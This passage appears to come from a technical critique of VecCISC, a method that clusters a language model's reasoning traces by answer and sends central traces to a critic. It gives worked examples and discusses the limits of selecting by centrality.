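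Two worked examples show what the clusters contain. In one, all 20 traces correctly answer that the film *Kingpin* is about bowling. The procedure was set to make nine clusters, and the two largest differ mainly in whether the trace goes through the other sports one by one. This is surface variation, since every trace recalls the plot. In the other example, a trace about dinosaur research turns into gibberish halfway through. The clustering groups it with two sensible traces instead of isolating it, and it stays out of the critic's input only because another trace is closer to the cluster's centre.

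Choosing the most central trace is a sensible way to avoid gibberish, but it doesn't protect against a shared error. If most of the traces that reach an answer misread the question in the same way, the central trace will too. A trace far from the others may be broken, or it may be the only one that takes a different approach.

The clusters also can't show whether differences in approach explain a split between answers. A cluster must be able to contain different answers for that, but VecCISC sorts traces by answer before clustering them. Its clusters would therefore account for all the disagreement even if they reflected only formatting. Petullo and colleagues don't claim to explain disagreement, and sorting by answer suits their purpose because it guarantees that every candidate answer reaches the critic.
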